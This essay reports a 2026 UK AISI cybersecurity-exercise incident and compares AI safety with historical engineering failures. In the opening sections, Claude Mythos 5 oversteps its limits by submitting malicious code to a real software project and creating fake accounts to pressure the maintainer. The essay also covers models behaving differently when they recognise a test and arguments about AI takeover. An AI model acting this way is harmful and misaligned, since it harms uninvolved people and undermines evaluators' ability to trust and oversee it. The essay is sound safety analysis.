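On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. The institute was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. According to its *Incident Report*, it had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model had acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict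 the model's use for hacking were off.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no resulting real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They replayed the run from just before the attack, with simulated responses in place of the real internet, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section with an instruction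 not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

But once the summary contained about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though rewording the question nearly eliminated it for three of them. Mythos 5 would have passed a safety test consisting only of questions in many of the situations where it went on to attack. The model did much the same thing in every replay, unlike the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks.

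The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. They had no access to the training details, so this remains a hypothesis. They also warn that such reasoning could make models harder to oversee.

### Fewer attacks and more awareness

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models on them to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

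| Developer | Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning for holding back mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of the exercise. Its result may therefore reflect a lack of ability more than an unwillingness to attack, and a developer who took it as a sign of good behaviour would have wrongly expected the same from the next two models. The result for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning correctly stated that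 the responses it received were fabricated.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also raised the possibility that the exercise was an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 had raised it in only 2 per cent of runs, although it identified the exercise's purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. The newer models may have attacked less because they were better behaved or because they had identified its purpose. Both changes appeared in the same models, so comparing generations cannot separate these explanations.

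If Opus 5 would still attack in 60 per cent of runs when unaware of the test, and never when it recognised the test, it must have recognised about 98 per cent of the tests to bring the overall rate down to 1 per cent. That share is high enough to make some real improvement plausible. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so the researchers cannot rule out awareness as the full explanation by counting how often the models mentioned being tested.

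The newer Claude models mostly wrote that they held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. An improved model would write this, but a model that had recognised the test might too. Better evidence would come from tests that models cannot tell from real use, or from repeating the exercise while internally suppressing the models' awareness of being tested.

### How much safety training has improved

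Anthropic ran its own experiments after finding four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one simulated exercise modelled on the incident involving Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, but they attacked in 1 per cent of runs or fewer in the British exercises. The rate depends heavily on the scenario, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for real use.

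In Anthropic's simulation, the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of old and new models because it gives a reason for the improvement. Biased reasoning had also generally declined across Anthropic's models since the Claude 4 series, but Mythos 5 did worse than other recent models, which a developer following the general trend would not have expected.

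Serious incidents also appear to be rare. The company's automated scan of about 481 million records, mostly from training and testing, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would undermine safety research and found no confirmed sabotage.

Still, Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested with a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports a similar gap with an earlier model, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only when Anthropic's staff began using it under monitoring.

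Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The model behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own tests, but the incidents had made the company less certain of its assessments.

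## Arguments over whether AI repeats the pattern

People have compared software with exploding boilers since at least 1992. The early comparisons were about programs that people wrote line by line, while later ones are about AI models, whose developers choose a training procedure but do not write the resulting behaviour.

### Leveson's boilers

In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1992), software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson compares steam engines with the computers that engineers were putting in control of aircraft, radiation machines and nuclear plants. Boiler makers had responded to explosions by adding safety valves and fusible plugs, yet the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson gives two reasons in the text reprinted by IEEE PSES. Engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler, and they assumed that owners and operators would treat the safety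 devices with care, even though overriding them got more work out of the engine.

Leveson's best software example is *N-version programming*, then common in airliner computers. Separate teams write the same program, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. The idea came from electronics, where engineers use majority voting among copies of a part because parts fail at random. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are independent, at least two programs fail together on about three inputs in a million. But if a tenth of each program's failures come on difficult inputs on which all three fail, the majority is wrong on about one input in ten thousand, more than thirty times as often. Leveson cites experiments that cast doubt on the assumption that the failures are independent.

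The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, trusted software so much that they left out the usual hardware interlocks against overdoses. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company added hardware protection.

Leveson wanted to make computers safer, not stop their spread. Watt had campaigned against high-pressure steam and Thomas Edison against high-voltage electricity, but she preferred the approach of Elihu Thomson, an inventor who also thought high voltage dangerous and designed safety devices for it. She advised engineers to keep critical programs simple and add complexity slowly. Ontario Hydro's computerised shutdown system for a nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough to check by formal methods as well as by testing, while the equivalent for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000.

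AI developers can hardly follow the advice about simplicity, because nobody can check billions of parameters one by one, and a model small enough to check would lose most of its usefulness. The lesson about interlocks applies more directly. In the British exercise of July 2026, the institute had left internet access on and the usual safeguards off, so the safety of outsiders depended largely on the model not taking harmful actions.

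### Alchemy and the steam engine

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, called machine learning alchemy while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading conference in the field. *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (Bownds, 2018) quotes a report of his complaint that researchers "do not know why some algorithms work and others don't". He thought alchemy was not good enough for systems that govern health care, though he wrote, "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine" (quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*).

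He and several colleagues later proposed remedies, such as removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which matter. Porian's team used a similar method to find the errors in Kaplan's scaling rule.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. His *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* argued that useful machines have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared the charge to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz," two pioneers of thermodynamics. He added that insisting on theory had already done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, although the networks worked well in practice.

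LeCun's example of Watt only partly supports his argument. Watt's low-pressure engines show that people can invent a machine before they have a theory of it, but he opposed using much higher pressures, and the worst explosions came after others used them. Still, thermodynamics would not have prevented most of those explosions. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, but boatmen at the time needed to know how overheated iron loses strength and how much a riveted seam weakens a plate. The Franklin Institute and Fairbairn found such things out by experiment.

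*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018), a comment on the exchange, also likens early cryptography to alchemy. People once trusted a cipher because they knew of no one who had broken it, and the Vigenère cipher was reputed to be unbreakable for about three centuries. Modern cryptographers define what an attacker can do, then try to prove that breaking the cipher would require solving a problem they believe is hard. Such a proof covers only the attacks in the definition, but a user can look up what those are.

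### Jordan's bridges

In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, the Berkeley computer scientist and statistician Michael Jordan wrote that people built bridges before civil engineering existed, and that some fell in ways nobody had foreseen. He thought society was at a similar stage with large systems that make decisions from data, and that it needed a new branch of engineering for them.

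One of Jordan's examples is an empirical rule that doctors applied outside its tested range. An ultrasound scan of his unborn child showed white spots around the heart, and a geneticist said these raised the risk of Down's syndrome to one in 20. Jordan traced the rule to a British study from a decade earlier, which had used a lower-resolution machine, and concluded that the spots on the newer machine were probably just noise. The geneticist replied that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. Some parents who received that warning would have chosen a follow-up test that carried a roughly one in 300 risk of miscarriage. The rule may have been sound for the old machine, but nobody had considered that it might depend on which machine was used.

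### Positions since 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that developers do not understand their models. He calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025).

High-pressure boilers are a counterexample to Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding of AI is unprecedented in technology, since builders sold them for decades without knowing why they exploded. His claim is stronger if it refers to how a machine normally works. Boiler makers knew what every plate and pipe was for, whereas AI developers cannot explain in detail why a model chooses one word over another. But even that has a precedent in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Amodei accepts in a footnote that people understand many things, including economies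 and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail.

Medicine also has a way to manage such ignorance. Regulators approve drugs based on trials, and each approval specifies doses and kinds of patient, so doctors can tell when a prescription goes beyond what the trials covered. This approach is harder to apply to AI because developers replace their models every few months, whereas a drug like aspirin stays the same.

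Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI much more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the book's website, describes AI today as closer to alchemy than to chemistry. They think people could eventually understand intelligence, but developers are nowhere near doing so. They think developers will get only one chance to make such an AI safe. People can experiment on AIs too weak to take over, but the first one strong enough to do so must already be safe, because nobody could correct it afterwards.

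In May 2026 Yudkowsky expanded on this in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which opens with Viking 1, a NASA probe that worked on Mars for six years. Controllers could correct mistakes by sending it new software, and in November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update overwrote data that the probe used to point its antenna, and they never regained contact, so they could not correct the error.

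Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and have good reason to be careful where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool made by the hospital-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures slow adoption and give people time to build defences.

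Slow adoption would help protect hospitals and power stations. As the July 2026 incident showed, it helps less against a model that can act on the internet, because such a model can reach people who never chose to adopt it.

### Warnings of a discrediting disaster

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in early 2026 that the rush to market could lead to AI's equivalent of the *Hindenburg* disaster. The German airship burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people, and the passenger airship industry never recovered.

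Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would make governments regulate. The remark is second-hand, and Russell did not name the executive. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says such executives do not stop because their investors would dismiss them. Boulton and Watt had a similar problem. The historians whom Leveson quotes point out that if the two had refused to develop steam power further, less skilled engineers would have taken the risk instead.

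The engineering cases give mixed support to the idea that one disaster can end a technology. Passengers kept travelling by steamboat after the *Moselle* exploded, and Washington State built another suspension bridge at Tacoma. Airships, however, already faced competition from aeroplanes, and the later Comets from the Boeing 707. Customers with a good alternative are probably quicker to give up on a technology, or on the company that makes it.

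Regulation after a disaster was more common, though it could take years to become effective, as the steamboat laws did.

### The argument in six premises

The argument that AI carries the same kind of risk as the boilers and bridges runs as follows:

1. Developers rely on rules that they trust because the rules worked on earlier models.
2. Each new generation of models takes some of those rules outside their tested range.
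3. An effect too small to notice inside the range can become decisive outside it.
4. Developers do not understand models well enough to know in advance which effects these will be.
5. Tests will not reliably reveal the effects before release.
6. Some of the resulting failures will do serious harm.

Premise 1 is largely true of both scaling laws and safety training. The AI rules also have a short track record. Engineers had used deflection theory for about thirty years before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened, while the standard method of training chatbots on human preferences dates only from about 2022.

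Premise 2 is hard to judge because it depends on which quantity matters. The steel bar in the column example had a familiar thickness and height but an unfamiliar slenderness. Nobody has found the equivalent of slenderness for AI. Model size looked like a candidate in the flawed-code experiments until other researchers produced the same misalignment in much smaller models. Developers know their models keep growing, but they cannot tell how far outside the tested range a new model is, or whether a modest update is safely inside it.

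The bridge and boiler disasters amply support premise 3, which claims only that such failures can happen. They don't show how often, and many record-breaking bridges have stood. Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar failure in AI, where selecting answers more strongly for a high score from a reward model eventually made them worse.

Premise 4 fits AI better than most of the engineering cases. French and American engineers allowed for more wind than Bouch did, and aircraft engineers knew about fatigue before the Comet flew, so the designers could have asked someone who had at least part of the answer. AI developers often have nobody to ask. This also makes independent review a weaker remedy, because outside reviewers share much of the developers' ignorance. Reviewers can still refuse to accept a claim without evidence, as OceanGate's first director of engineering did.

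Premise 5 is too strong. The Comet's fatigue test misled its makers, but tests of OceanGate's scale models showed the danger, and the Quebec Bridge's designers skipped a test they could have run. A test exposed the attacks by Mythos 5, although Anthropic's checks before release had missed behaviour that severe. A safer claim is that developers will miss some of these effects and misread some of the tests that catch them.

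Premise 6 is plausible for harm on the scale of past engineering disasters, but the cases don't support anything much larger. A bridge endangers only the people on or near it, and even the *Sultana* explosion killed fewer than two thousand people. The claim that AI will threaten humanity needs a separate argument about what a very capable system could do, which Yudkowsky and Soares try to provide.

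### What makes AI safer to extend

Developers can test a model far more often than any engineer could test a bridge. The British researchers ran each model hundreds of times through simulated exercises, where failures killed nobody. But that is still few runs compared with real use. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, which, at 95 per cent confidence, is consistent with a true rate of up to 1 per cent, or 10,000 attempted attacks in a million similar tasks.

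AI researchers can also rerun a failure from exactly the same starting point, as they did with the July attack. Investigators of boiler explosions and the Comet losses had to work from damaged or missing evidence.

AI models can also be fixed faster than aircraft. Comets stayed out of passenger service for more than four years after the second accident in 1954. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it within hours, and one correction reaches every user. But if anyone can download a model, its developer cannot recall the copies.

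OpenAI has based much of its case for gradual release on this kind of learning. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), it said it would release less powerful systems first so that it could learn, adapt, and face fewer situations where it had only one chance to get things right. Staff use can serve as an early stage of release, as it did with Mythos Preview. But developers who release models in small steps can still move gradually into danger, as suspension-bridge designers did.

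Most AI failures so far have been survivable, so people could learn from them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that experiments and trial and error would teach people a great deal before any AI was strong enough to take over. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith questions whether there has to be a single decisive moment. He ties the idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He also distinguishes the case where one AI could do this alone from cases that involve many.

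Yudkowsky disputes that the lessons people can learn from weaker systems will be good enough for a system that could take over. Tests on weak systems cannot settle this disagreement about extrapolation by themselves, for the same reason that more tests on short steel bars could not reveal the strength of a long one.

### What makes AI harder to extend safely

AI has no agreed factor of safety. An engineer can calculate one for a bridge by dividing its strength by its load, because both are forces, but nobody has a unit for how much temptation a model can withstand or will encounter. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell argues that companies should have to prove their systems safe and beneficial, but he admits that "safe" is difficult to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft.

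Developers don't have a complete list of failure modes either. Researchers discovered the broad effects of training on flawed code only in 2025. Bridge designers also had an incomplete list before 1940, though they added to it over generations.

Copying a design makes the worst case of a hidden flaw far worse, though the average number of flawed products stays the same. Suppose every new design has a one in a thousand chance of a fatal flaw. Among a thousand separately designed bridges, one on average will have such a flaw, and engineers can learn from the first failure. A thousand copies of one design will usually have no such flaw, but there is a one in a thousand chance that all of them have it. AI companies run the same model for millions of people, and if they use one copy to check another's work, both may miss the same error. Leveson gave a similar warning about systems that take a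 vote among several programs. The Comet airliners shared a design but failed at different times because small manufacturing differences made some cabins last longer than others. By contrast, copies of an AI model have identical parameters, so they differ only in their inputs and any randomness in how they produce outputs.

A steel column does not behave differently because an engineer is watching, but a model that recognises a test might.

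AI's abilities are also growing much faster than bridge spans did, and some faults take time to appear. The Comet airliners lost off Elba and Naples had each flown for months before their cabins failed. If a fault in an AI model takes a year of use to appear, several successors will already be in service.

In January 2026 Amodei described this growth as smooth and unyielding in another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. In published notes on the essay, Glenn Lockwood objects to the word "smooth", arguing that scaling laws are jagged up close and smooth only from a distance. Lockwood compares the smooth reading to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. The jaggedness matters for safety testing because an average trend is a poor guide to when a model will acquire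 a particular dangerous skill.

### Whether a theory would help

Moisseiff had a good theory of steady loads, and it contributed to the collapse at Tacoma by making deep trusses look wasteful.

A theory of AI could mislead developers in the same way. If researchers extended the derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues to the whole scaling formula, developers could forecast loss more reliably and might spend more confidently on larger models, while still knowing little about whether those models would deceive anyone.

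A theory can prevent a failure only if it covers the mechanism that causes it. Once engineers understood flutter, they could use the ratio U/(fB) to apply results from a model bridge deck to a real one. AI developers routinely experiment on small models, but they have no comparable ratio for working out when good behaviour in a small model will carry over to a large one.

Engineers can sometimes compensate for missing theory by using more material, as the Quebec Bridge's designers could have done. The nearest equivalent for AI may be to limit what a model can do, for example by cutting off its internet access or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Such limits reduce the harm from unforeseen failures but make the model less useful.

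### What interpretability can supply

Interpretability research aims to work out what happens inside a model. Amodei recounts how researchers at Anthropic found that most of a model's neurons, the small units that respond to patterns in the text, responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. They then found combinations of neurons that each matched one recognisable concept, and called these *features*. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed part of this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that most individual neurons are understandable.

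Researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affected its behaviour. Researchers can also trace some chains of reasoning. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

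Such methods can uncover faults. In one Anthropic experiment, a team gave a model a hidden flaw and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Anthropic also uses such tools to study evaluation awareness. Questioning a model cannot by itself settle whether it behaves differently in tests, since a deceptive model could give the same answers as an honest one.

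But the tools cannot yet show that a model has no serious faults. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them. *Titan*'s strain gauges had a similar limitation because they covered only parts of the hull.

Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In 2025, Amodei was less sure of that date. He would bet on a dependable method within five to ten years, but thought AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.
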